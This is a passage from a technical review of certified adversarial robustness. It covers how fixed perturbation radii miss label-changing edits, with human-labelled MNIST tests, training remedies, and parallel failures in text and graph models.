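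This overlap can't come from the images themselves, because the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 54/255 apart and balls of radius 2/255 around them are far from touching. Yang and colleagues treat the space between known images as empty, while Zhang and Sun fill it with bumps, but neither team asked people what the images in that space show.

Zhang and Sun propose a stricter score, which has the same problem. It counts an image as a success only if the network also gives sampled neighbours their own correct labels. This is closer to what a user of a certificate wants, and it lowered their CIFAR-10 result from 60.12% to 54.26%. But no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie within 2/255 of each other, so the conflicting labels probably come from the estimated distribution too.

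Zhang and Sun answer the objection about separation by arguing that photographs lose information, so the same picture could show a cat or the back of a dog. They cite CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and gave uncertain labels to more than a third of them. Some images are certainly ambiguous, but one careless answer is enough to create disagreement about a clear image.

Their estimate of the original Bayes error, between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, also looks too high. If the error were at least 3.1%, no classifier should exceed 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, apart from sampling error. But *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses an off-the-shelf classifier with a test accuracy of 97.9%.

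#### Whether results respect the limit

An L2 ball of radius 0.435 covers the whole L∞ ball of radius 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, so smoothing results at that L2 radius can be compared with the limit. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) certified 81% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5, using extra training data. Their best figure at 0.435 must lie between these, and linear interpolation gives 67.7%, almost exactly the supposed limit. Smoothing had thus roughly matched the best result on Zhang and Sun's list four years earlier, and may already have reached the limit. The Lipschitz-based model of Hu and colleagues from 2026 is still below the limit at about the same radius.

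Results under attack give a stronger reason to doubt the limit. It is supposed to hold for every classifier, certified or not, and it can't rise as the radius grows. But the network of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. If the limit were right, more than 6% of the test images would have an adversarial example within 2/255 that AutoAttack missed even though it searched a ball four times as wide. Attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples, so this is possible but seems unlikely.

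Training methods may explain much of the low certified accuracy. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that certified networks are less accurate than adversarially trained ones on both clean and attacked images. De Palma trained certified networks to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network throughout the ball. This significantly improved the trade-off between certified and ordinary accuracy, so the data was evidently not the only constraint.

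In a second paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) allow the prediction to change in a small share of the ball and prove that the limit rises as that share grows. Such changes may be acceptable for random disturbances like those Siedel and colleagues test, but an attacker can search for the small share where the prediction changes.

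## Why a single radius is too small for some changes and too large for others

A smaller radius makes a certificate less likely to cover changes that alter an image's label, but it also leaves out larger changes that don't. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single radius solves both problems, because distances between pixel values don't match the way people label images.

### When a distance agrees with the labels

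They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if, for every image x,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

A single radius around an image x can separate changes that keep its label from changes that alter it only if every image with the same label is closer to x than any image with a different label. For example, a thin, slanted 3 would have to be closer to a thick, upright 3 than to any 5. L∞ distance doesn't meet this condition on the datasets that Park and colleagues measured, where two images of the same class can be the maximum possible distance apart.

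Suppose some harmless change to x is larger than the class-changing distance ε*(x), and a model has a certificate of radius ε for x.

- If ε is below ε*(x), the harmless change lies outside the ball, and the model may misclassify the changed image.
- If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball covers a change of class, which the model is certain to miss.

A small radius only leaves room for an error, since a model can be right far outside its certified ball.

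### Replacing an object and adding noise

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with two ImageNet photographs. In one, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19. In the other, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change of length 22. They also added random noise of the same length to each original, which left the bird and the crab easy to recognise. A classifier should change its prediction for the new object but not for the noise, yet any L2 ball centred on the original photograph that contains the noisy version also contains the version with the new object.

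They describe the noise as imperceptible. If the photographs are 224 × 224 pixels, the noise has a root-mean-square size of 12 to 15 grey levels, which many viewers would probably notice. Visible noise doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the label staying the same. Gaziv and colleagues found that even noise of length 30 hardly affected how people classified animals.

For the goldfinch, any radius of 19 or more includes the pineapple, while any smaller radius excludes noise of length 30. The largest customary ImageNet radius, 3.0, is far below 19. How much of an object an attacker can replace within a given L2 radius depends on the object's size. If the new pixel values differ from the old ones by a root mean square of 0.3, replacing a square patch k pixels wide changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.3 × √3 × k. A radius of 19 therefore allows a patch about 37 pixels wide,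 and a radius of 3.0 allows one about 6 pixels wide. Few ImageNet labels depend on a patch that small, but the correct label for a distant traffic light might.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper by much the same team, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give an example in which a harmful change is shorter than a nearly invisible one. Removing a tennis ball from a photograph and leaving a strawberry took a change of length 23.2, while the nearly invisible change had a length of 24.3. They concede that the case is ambiguous because the original showed both objects.

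L∞ has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern with an L∞ size of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. A random change of the same size doesn't change what the image shows in this way.

The right radius also varies between images. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give an example with four points on a plane. The two on the left have opposite classes and are 0.2 apart, and the two on the right also have opposite classes but are 1.1 apart. The left pair allows a radius of at most 0.1, while the right pair allows 0.55. A horizontal boundary that passes just 0.1 from one of the right-hand points gets a perfect score at radius 0.1, so moving it to a safer place would not improve the score. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric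 Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, make the same objection to fixed radii. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly noticed that some pairs of handwritten digit classes were easier to turn into each other than others.

### Why nobody can simply write down a better distance

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a replacement for L2 and L∞ that fully agrees with human judgment is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

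Suppose someone had such a distance for handwritten digits. They could store one labelled example of each digit and give any new digit the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 3, the stored 3 shares its label and the other nine examples don't, so the stored 3 is nearest by the definition of alignment. Ten examples would therefore be enough to classify every readable digit correctly.

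The proof also works in reverse. Given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is fully aligned, but it doesn't help us choose a radius. A certificate of radius 0.5 would mean that the model gives every image in a class the same label, and checking that would require the perfect classifier.

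The lemma rules out using a simple formula for similarity to make every ball correct. But it concerns perfect alignment over all possible images, which is much more than a certificate needs. Even in ordinary L2 or L∞, a certificate covers no change of class if its radius is below every ε*(x). The lemma also doesn't rule out a distance that is better than L2 without being perfect, such as one that assigns a much larger distance to replacing a goldfinch than to adding noise to it. It doesn't show that a robust and accurate classifier is impossible either, since the oracle would be one.

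### Why an overly robust model can pass its tests

A model that misses changes of class can still do well on a test set, because the test set may contain none of the images it gets wrong. MNIST digits, for example, are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include the altered digits that people label differently from the originals.

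Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Strokes added in a grey just below half brightness can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader. The rounding that protects the classifier from small changes also erases these strokes, so the classifier still labels the image a 1.

To do well on new test images, an overly robust model also needs a feature that predicts the label and persists through large changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This number is presumably a poor predictor of whether a figure is an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good one among MNIST digits, and changing pixel values by 0.4 hardly affects it.

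They make the idea precise with an artificial task. A hidden value z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two main features:

- x₁ = z/2, so it is +0.5 or −0.5. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.

Outside the dataset, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the label. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual inputs. In the model, this lowers k to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or 95.5%.

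The table compares a classifier that reads only x₁ with one that reads only x₂. It leaves out the small rate of labelling mistakes in the original model. The last column scores every point in the ball against its own label rather than the centre's label.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Standard robust accuracy, L∞ 0.4 | Standard robust accuracy, L∞ 0.99 | Right about every point, L∞ 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
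| Reads x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads x₂ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can move x₂ from 1 to 0.01 but can't change its sign, so the classifier that uses x₂ never changes its answer. Its answer stays the same even when a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ flips the true class. The classifier that uses x₁ changes its answer exactly when the true class changes, but standard robust accuracy counts each of these correct answers as a failure. A developer who picks the model with the best robust accuracy will therefore choose the x₂ classifier at a radius of 0.99, even though x₁ defines the class, but will correctly choose the x₁ classifier at 0.4.

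Real images can contain such features too. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 images that predicted the class in both the training and the test data, and left it in place during attacks. The model's robust accuracy rose as the cue became more reliable, although colour had nothing to do with the true class. A lighting cue had the same effect. An irrelevant feature can therefore raise a robustness score, but the experiment didn't test whether the models also missed changes of class.

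### Two spheres, two kinds of attack

Searching only for changes that alter the prediction can miss serious errors. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with a classifier that must tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and share a centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A perfect classifier would use the point's distance from the centre. Their classifier ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, computes the length of the vector formed by the other 490, and compares it with a threshold midway between the two classes in the training data. It is almost always right on randomly drawn points, because ten coordinates usually contribute little to the length.

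Suppose b is 1.13. For a typical outer point, the 490 visible coordinates have length about 1.29 and the ten hidden ones about 0.18. An attacker can shrink the visible part to just under 1.13 and stretch the hidden part to 0.64, which keeps the point on the outer sphere. The total change has length about 0.49. The true class stays the same but the prediction changes, so this is a sensitivity-based error.

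For a typical inner point, the visible part has length 0.99 and the hidden part 0.14. The attacker leaves the visible part unchanged and stretches the hidden part to 0.84, a change of about 0.70. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier ignores the hidden part and still outputs "inner", which is an invariance-based error.

Sensitivity attacks fail on inner points because the visible part of an inner point can't be longer than 1, so no move along the inner sphere takes it past 1.13 and changes the prediction. Invariance attacks fail on correctly classified outer points because the visible part of such a point is longer than 1.13, so it can't reach the inner sphere while keeping its prediction. A tester who tried only sensitivity attacks, and mostly on inner points, would conclude that the classifier was almost perfectly robust.

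Testers need both attacks, even though both end at outer points with an unusually short visible part, which might make an invariance-based error seem like an ordinary adversarial example approached from the other class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) explains that a limited budget may let a tester reach the region of errors from one class but not from the other. The extreme case is a constant classifier, against which no sensitivity attack ever succeeds.

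Gosch and colleagues also found overly robust models outside image recognition. They studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, when an attacker can add or remove a few links. Many nodes have so few links that an attacker with a small budget can cut them off from all their original neighbours. On artificial graphs with known class probabilities, every model they assessed kept its prediction past the point where another class had become more likely. The researchers could calculate the best answer for each altered graph, so they didn't need human labels.

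### Whether robustness or the radius is at fault

These examples may count against robustness itself or only against overly large radii, depending partly on what counts as an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that researchers compare the prediction for an altered input x′ with three different things: the prediction for the original x, the correct label of x, or the correct label of x′. Only a mismatch with the correct label of x′ guarantees that the model is wrong about x′. The three comparisons agree if the model is right about x and no change within the budget alters the correct label. Standard robust accuracy uses the correct label of x, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still does.

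A perfect classifier can fail if its predictions on perturbed inputs are scored against the label of the original input x. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give the example of parity, where the input is a string of zeros and ones and the label is whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. Changing any one of those positions changes the correct label, so with a budget of one position the true labelling function has a robust accuracy of zero. If the budget covers the whole input space, a constant function scores best, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) gives a more practical example, in which removing one key tile can make a video game level impossible to finish. A classifier that predicts whether players can finish the level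 should then change its answer.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, attribute the supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of an adversarial change. They count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human viewer, gives the altered input the same label as before. They prove that if the reference is as accurate as possible, the classifier with the best combined score for accuracy and robustness is also as accurate as possible. Under the usual definition, this result also requires the radius ε to be smaller than the distance from almost every input to the nearest point with a different label.

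Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, call the usual objective "an overcorrection towards smoothness" and measure its effect. Let E be the usual robust error, the average worst gap in the ball between the model's class probabilities at x′ and the true ones at x. Let E′ use the true probabilities at x′ instead, and let C be the average largest gap between the true probabilities at x and at x′. Then

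|E − C| ≤ E′ ≤ E + C.

If labels never change within the ball, the usual error E equals the real error E′. If they do change, a model with E = 0 still has a nonzero real error, C. In a one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12. Both errors fell at first during training, but E′ began to rise once E dropped below 0.12.

Chowdhury and Urner prove that a radius slightly above the limit can make the best robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs. For example, two equally common inputs of opposite classes might be one unit apart. With a radius just under 0.5, a classifier can be right throughout the balls around both inputs. Just above 0.5, the balls overlap and no classifier can be right throughout both. A constant classifier then has the best possible robust score, 50%. Some accurate classifiers also score 50%, so the robust score doesn't distinguish them from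 the constant one. Chowdhury and Urner also prove a reassuring result for smaller radii. If a share s of inputs lie within the radius of the most accurate classifier's boundary, the best robust classifier's ordinary error is at most s above the minimum.

These proofs show that robustness and accuracy don't conflict in principle, but they don't give a developer a better certificate. The definitions of Suggala and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues require the correct label, or its probability, at every point in the ball. Anyone who could supply that for photographs would already have solved the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues found the same difficulty with aligned distances.

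Tramèr and colleagues partly agree with the objection, since they attribute the errors to "mis-specified bounds". In their artificial task, the harm from x₂ disappears at any radius below 0.5, where reading x₁ is both more accurate and more robust. There is a gap in their proof that the most accurate classifier would be too sensitive to tiny changes. The proof relies on other, weakly predictive features, but the label depends only on x₁, apart from random labelling mistakes, so the most accurate classifier can ignore every other feature. The task therefore shows what goes wrong when the radius is too large, but doesn't show that robustness at a suitable radius is harmful.

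They also make a stronger claim, that training for robustness even within conservative bounds makes models miss more changes of class. They base this on experiments with MNIST networks rather than on the geometric argument. A certificate with a radius below ε*(x) can't force such an error, so any harm would have to come from how training changes the model's predictions beyond that radius, and it may depend on the budget. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) re-examines a related claim, that adversarial training makes models less reliable when misleading cues in the data change, and reports counterexamples at smaller budgets.

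The objection doesn't remove the problem of harmless changes outside the ball. A developer who keeps the goldfinch's radius well below 19 avoids certifying the pineapple as a bird, but has no guarantee that the model will recognise the goldfinch under heavier noise that wouldn't confuse a person.

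## Testing a certified model for missed changes of class

A certified model gives the same answer everywhere inside the certified ball, so testing it for missed changes of class only requires finding edits within the ball that change people's answers. On handwritten digits, one person using an image editor found such edits for 88% of the images tried, at a radius where a published model had a certified accuracy of 87%.

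### The procedure

1. Draw images at random from the test set and record which ones the model classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius ε.
2. For each image, search for the smallest edit that shows another class. The search can use a different model as a guide, a training image of the other class, or a person with an image editor.
3. Save the edited image in the format the model will receive, and check that it lies within ε of the original.
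4. Mix the edited images with unaltered ones and ask several people to label them, without revealing the original label or the model's prediction.
5. Count a change of class only if a majority, of a size fixed in advance, agrees on the same new label.
6. Run the model on the edited images and compare its predictions with people's labels.

If an image has a valid certificate, the model must give the same answer for any altered version within the certified radius. A different answer would point to a mistake in the proof, the units or the file conversion. If the image has no certificate, the model's answer may change.

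*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a labelling protocol for a related problem that would also work here. Several people label each image, nobody sees the same picture at two levels of change, and unaltered images serve as attention checks. A control set contains random noise of the same L2 length as each edit. People can also answer "cannot tell", which matters because a model can keep its label after a picture becomes unrecognisable. Such a picture has no valid new label, so this failure differs from a missed change of class. Borji made such images for CIFAR-10 classifiers, which stayed almost fully confident, while a separately trained classifier recognised only 48.5% of the images at the largest change.

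### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues automated the search on MNIST, with one version for L0 distance, which counts the pixels that differ, and another for an L∞ budget. Neither version uses the model under test, so one set of edited digits can test any number of models. Reusing the set saves money because the human labels are the expensive part.

Suppose the original is an 8. The L0 search works like this:

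1. Take the training images of all the other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. None of this should alter which digit people see.
3. Pick the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the range from black to white.
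5. Group the marked pixels into clusters and apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Score the candidates with an image generator trained on labelled digits, which estimates how plausible each one is as a 3.

In the published example, one cluster of changed pixels is enough to turn the 8 into a 3, and another only adds needless pixels at the bottom. Dropping the unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels, and the search took minutes per image.

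An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so leaving some pixels unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to others, and the L∞ search omits the clustering. The search picks a target class that tends to give convincing results, such as 7 or 4 when the original is a 1. It then aligns an image of that class with the original and moves each of the original's pixel values towards that image by up to ε. On a purely black and white digit with ε = 0.3, a new stroke reaches a brightness of only 0.3, and an old stroke that should disappear fades only to 0.7.

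For the manual version, the team built an editor that lets a person change individual pixels within the budget, and one of them edited 50 random test digits. A person can concentrate on the stroke that distinguishes two digits, and can hide an old stroke by dimming it and brightening the background beside it, which lowers the contrast between them from 1 to 1 − 2ε. A new stroke on a black background has a contrast of at most ε. At ε = 0.3, the old stroke still has the higher contrast (0.4 versus 0.3), but at ε = 0.4 the new one does (0.4 versus 0.2).

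### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half unaltered and half drawn at random from the edited ones. Under the stated rule, an edit succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a digit other than the original label. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Edit | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
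| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 more than tripled the success of hand editing. This may be because a new stroke can stand out more than a half-erased one only when ε is above one third.

Two of the figures are probably too high for the 70% rule. For the L0 edits, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, a total of 107 out of 100 images. In an earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues report 48, 34 and 18, which total 100. They also report 14 relabelled images at L∞ 0.3, although their table lists 21%. The higher figures probably count every image whose most common answer was a new digit, a rule that both papers use when they compare models. The safer figures are therefore 48% and 14%. This problem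 does not affect the 88% because, according to the text, those edits met the 70% rule.

Each image also received few answers. Forty people each saw 50 edited digits, giving 2,000 answers for at least 350 edited images. If the answers were spread evenly, each image got fewer than six, so a single answer could decide whether an edit succeeded.

### Which models noticed

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the edited digits that people had labelled differently after the edit. ABS is a defence that compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The adversarially trained network comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained it at 0.3. In the table, agreement is the share of these digits to which the model gave people's new label.

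| Model | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The models with the best robust accuracy at 0.3 missed every change of class at that budget. Binary-ABS also looks fairly robust at 0.4, with a score of 60%, but it disagreed with people about 92% of the relabelled digits. (The adversarially trained network never claimed robustness at 0.4, so its last two figures don't count against it.)

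The 33% and 0% at a budget of 0.3 are 7 and 0 of only 21 images. If each model were equally likely to be right when only one of them was, a split as uneven as 7 to 0 would still occur one time in 64. The L0 edits give a larger sample of 55 images, on which the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a defence designed to resist changes to a few pixels.

The comparison also depends on which undefended network one picks. Jacobsen and colleagues used one that agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 edits and none of the L∞ edits, hardly better than the defended models. Training one architecture at several budgets is a cleaner test. Tramèr and colleagues did this for L∞ budgets up to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Budgets below 0.1 already reduced it, so they claim that even conservative radii do harm.

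This insensitivity also extended to larger perturbations, where training gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it missed more changes of class at 0.3 and above than an undefended network did.

A test report should give a model's mistakes as a share of all the images the tester started with. Agreement with people's new labels is scored only on edits that changed those labels, which makes edits at 0.3 look like a stronger attack on the undefended network than edits at 0.4, with 33% agreement instead of 51%. A smaller edit that changes people's labels is more likely to leave the model's output the same, because it alters the image less. Across all 100 original images, the larger edits caused more mistakes. The undefended network's output differed from people's new label on 14 images at 0.3 and 18 at 0.4, and Binary-ABS's output differed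 on 21 and 34.

### A certificate that guarantees mistakes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, developed the certified defence that failed this test, although nobody has found an error in its proof. During training, interval bound propagation quickly computes bounds for each layer, and a second calculation works backwards from the output to tighten them. At a radius of 0.4, their best MNIST network had no proof that its prediction was correct and constant for 12.06% of test images, improving on the best earlier result of 15.01%.

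Tramèr and colleagues tested a pre-trained network from this project with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at 0.4. On the 100 automated edits at that budget, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, which is a pass by the usual scoring. But they matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). Since only four predictions differed from the original label, the network must have kept that label on at least 33 of the 37 digits that people had relabelled. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

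Let c be the certified accuracy and s the share of images whose class can change within the radius. At least c + s − 1 of all images must then be both correctly certified and open to a change of class. On CIFAR-10, c and s are too small to force any such overlap. Here c = 0.87 and s = 0.88, so for at least 75% of test images the ball contains a digit that the network provably misclassifies. The network is right throughout the ball for at most 25% of images, although its certified accuracy seems to guarantee at least 87%.

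This calculation assumes that the 50 digits are representative of the test set. They were drawn at random, but with a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for s is about 76% to 94%. At the lower end, the overlap is still 63%. The result is weaker at the usual MNIST radius of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues certified 93% of test images at that radius, and hand editing changed the label of 26%, so the overlap is at least 19%. Using the 14% that met the 70% rule in the automated search lowers this bound to 7%.

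### How far the result extends

One person did all the hand editing. A more skilful editor might have changed more labels, so the success rates are lower bounds on what is possible, apart from sampling error and disagreement between raters.

MNIST is unusually easy both to certify and to attack, because its nearly binary pixels let networks reach a certified radius of 0.4 and a single stroke can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because no other image dataset had models that were strongly robust at such large radii, and they expect the same problem elsewhere once models improve. They note that some defences for CIFAR-10 already target changes of 32/255, which can blend one class into another. Changes of 8/255 are enough for people to label a few CIFAR-10 images differently.

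The edited digits also look unnatural, with grey strokes that a scanner would rarely produce. This is a good reason to worry less about them if a system faces only accidental changes. It is a weak reason if the certificate is meant to protect against attackers, because the noise patterns attackers use are no more natural. An attacker who wants a clerk to read one amount on a cheque and a machine to read another needs this kind of image.

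*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for photographs that does use the model. In one example, the search starts from a photo of a goose and moves step by step towards a photo of a Scottish terrier. From each step it removes the part that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then adds a small correction that raises this confidence. The final picture looks like a terrier, but the network still labels it a goose with very high confidence. The search worked for every pairing of five photographs, on both a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

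These results can't refute a certificate, because the search has no distance limit. The final picture is also almost identical to the terrier photo, so one could equally call it an ordinary adversarial example made from that photo. Inside a certified ball, a tester could skip the correction and move directly toward the other class.

### Training models to notice the change

Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker that rotates and shifts each training digit before adding L∞ noise. A 5 remains a 5 after a small rotation, but some rotated 5s lie close to a particular 3 in pixel distance. A network that keeps the same output under every large change to the 3 will therefore misclassify some of those 5s, which raises its training loss.

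As expected, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the noise budget grew. The networks also agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits at 0.4, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. The same combined attack could serve as a quick check on the radius. If a model's robust accuracy collapses when the attack can also rotate and shift the test digits, its radius may be too large.

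A more direct remedy is to train on the edited digits with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, generated digits with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues. They tested the networks on the hand-edited digits that Tramèr and colleagues had published with their code. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues used 500 edited digits with the algorithm's labels and 500 that ten people had labelled. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

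| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attack, 0.3 | Hand-edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, then edited digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| Adversarial, then edited digits with people's labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds of attack together, with people's labels | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

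The first two rows support the finding that adversarial training makes networks miss more changes of class, this time with the same architecture. Training on the edited digits afterwards removed much of the network's protection against ordinary attacks. Training on edited digits and ordinary attacks together kept most of that protection and recovered about 13 of the 22 percentage points lost on edited digits through adversarial training. It did not beat standard training on those digits, but it gave a better compromise between the two kinds of robustness.

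The team calculated that combined training gives the highest overall accuracy if between 43% and 90% of attacks are edited digits. Adversarial training alone is better below that range, and standard training is better above it. The results fluctuated during training. At one point the combined network reached 87% accuracy on ordinary attacks and 76% on edited digits, but a developer would need separate validation data to know when to stop training.

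For a network with standard training, using the algorithm's labels reduced accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. Rauter and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't determine labels correctly. They describe its label as that of the "starting input". If that means the original digit, this training taught the network to ignore the changes it was supposed to detect. Either way, someone has to look at the edited images before using them for training, because many edits don't change what people see.

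### The same failure in text

Testers can generate label-changing edits much more easily for text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model obstinate if it keeps its answer after the meaning has changed, and fickle if it changes its answer after a harmless edit. To test for obstinacy, they replaced one word with its opposite. For example, a model classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. It still did so, with 97.6% confidence, after they replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one question.

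The table compares attack success rates for several ways of training BERT, a language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Lower rates are better. SAFER is a certified method that randomly replaces words with similar ones during training, and A2T is ordinary adversarial training with word substitutions.

| Training | Attack with synonyms | Attack with opposites |
|---|---|---|
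| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model more obstinate. The success rate of antonym attacks rose even more for RoBERTa, a related model, from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T hardly changed this rate for either model, so greater robustness to synonyms doesn't always make a model more obstinate.

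SAFER's list of similar words may be part of the cause. It contains words with nearby vectors in GloVe, which bases each word's vector on the words that appear near it. Opposites often appear in similar sentences, so some of the supposed synonyms may reverse the meaning. The certificate would then cover inputs whose correct label has changed, as the certificate for digits does at a radius of 0.4.

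Balanced training moves a sentence and its synonym version closer together in the model's internal representation and moves the version with an opposite further away. This greatly reduced obstinacy and kept accuracy on unaltered text about the same, but it lost more than half of SAFER's gain in robustness to synonyms. The substitution rule that supplies the labels isn't always right. For example, changing "great" to "bad" in a remark about the weather may not affect whether another sentence follows. Chen and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which a single opposite usually changes the answer. In another test that added or removed negations, greater robustness to synonyms made the model more obstinate on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on the sentence task above.

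### Graphs with answers nobody has to label

In some graph problems, a computer can calculate the correct answer after every edit. On Gosch and colleagues' artificial graphs, changing three links was enough to change the most likely class of 47% of nodes in one setting. In another setting, 30.3% of one network's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the correct class had changed. Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links, reduced this to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. With a stronger attack, the 30.3% figure fell to 11.4%, so these percentages depend on the attack as well as the model.

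Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, used exact answers to study what happens when a model is trained to ignore harmless edits. Their networks had to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a graph. When a second graph is attached through a single link, no loop can run through both parts, so the correct answer for every original link provably stays the same. Attaching it through two links creates such a loop, and the heaviest link on the loop drops out of the tree. They kept only cases in which an original link dropped out, and checked each one with a standard algorithm.

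Before this training, the model wrongly changed an answer after 2.9% of the single-link attachments. Three training methods reduced this to between 0.5% and 2.0%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. But the model also missed many more two-link attachments after training, changing its answer for the affected link in only 66% to 79% of cases, down from 97.6%.

Another check did not detect this loss. Dong and Qin also lowered the weight of an existing link enough for it to enter the tree, without attaching anything. The models still detected about 99.5% of these changes, so a tester who used only this check would have concluded that the training caused no loss. The two kinds of edit also differ in other ways, including how the team chose the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that a sensitivity test can miss a loss if its edits don't resemble the ones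 the model learned to ignore. For an image model trained to ignore L∞ noise, a tester should therefore include class changes made within an L∞ budget as well as large replacements of whole objects.

This loss is avoidable on this task. Dong and Qin ran the original network separately on each part of the graph that stays connected when any one point is removed. An attachment through a single link doesn't alter those parts, so this eliminated the wrong changes, and the model still responded to 98.1% of the two-link attachments. The method needs a known way to divide the problem, and there isn't one for photographs. Dong and Qin also suggest training on attachments that do change the answer, as Rauter and colleagues did with digits, but haven't tested this.

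## Letting the radius or the distance measure vary

A developer who finds that one pixel radius doesn't suit every image has five alternatives. Two change how the model is trained, and three change which alterations a test or proof has to cover.

| Alternative | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
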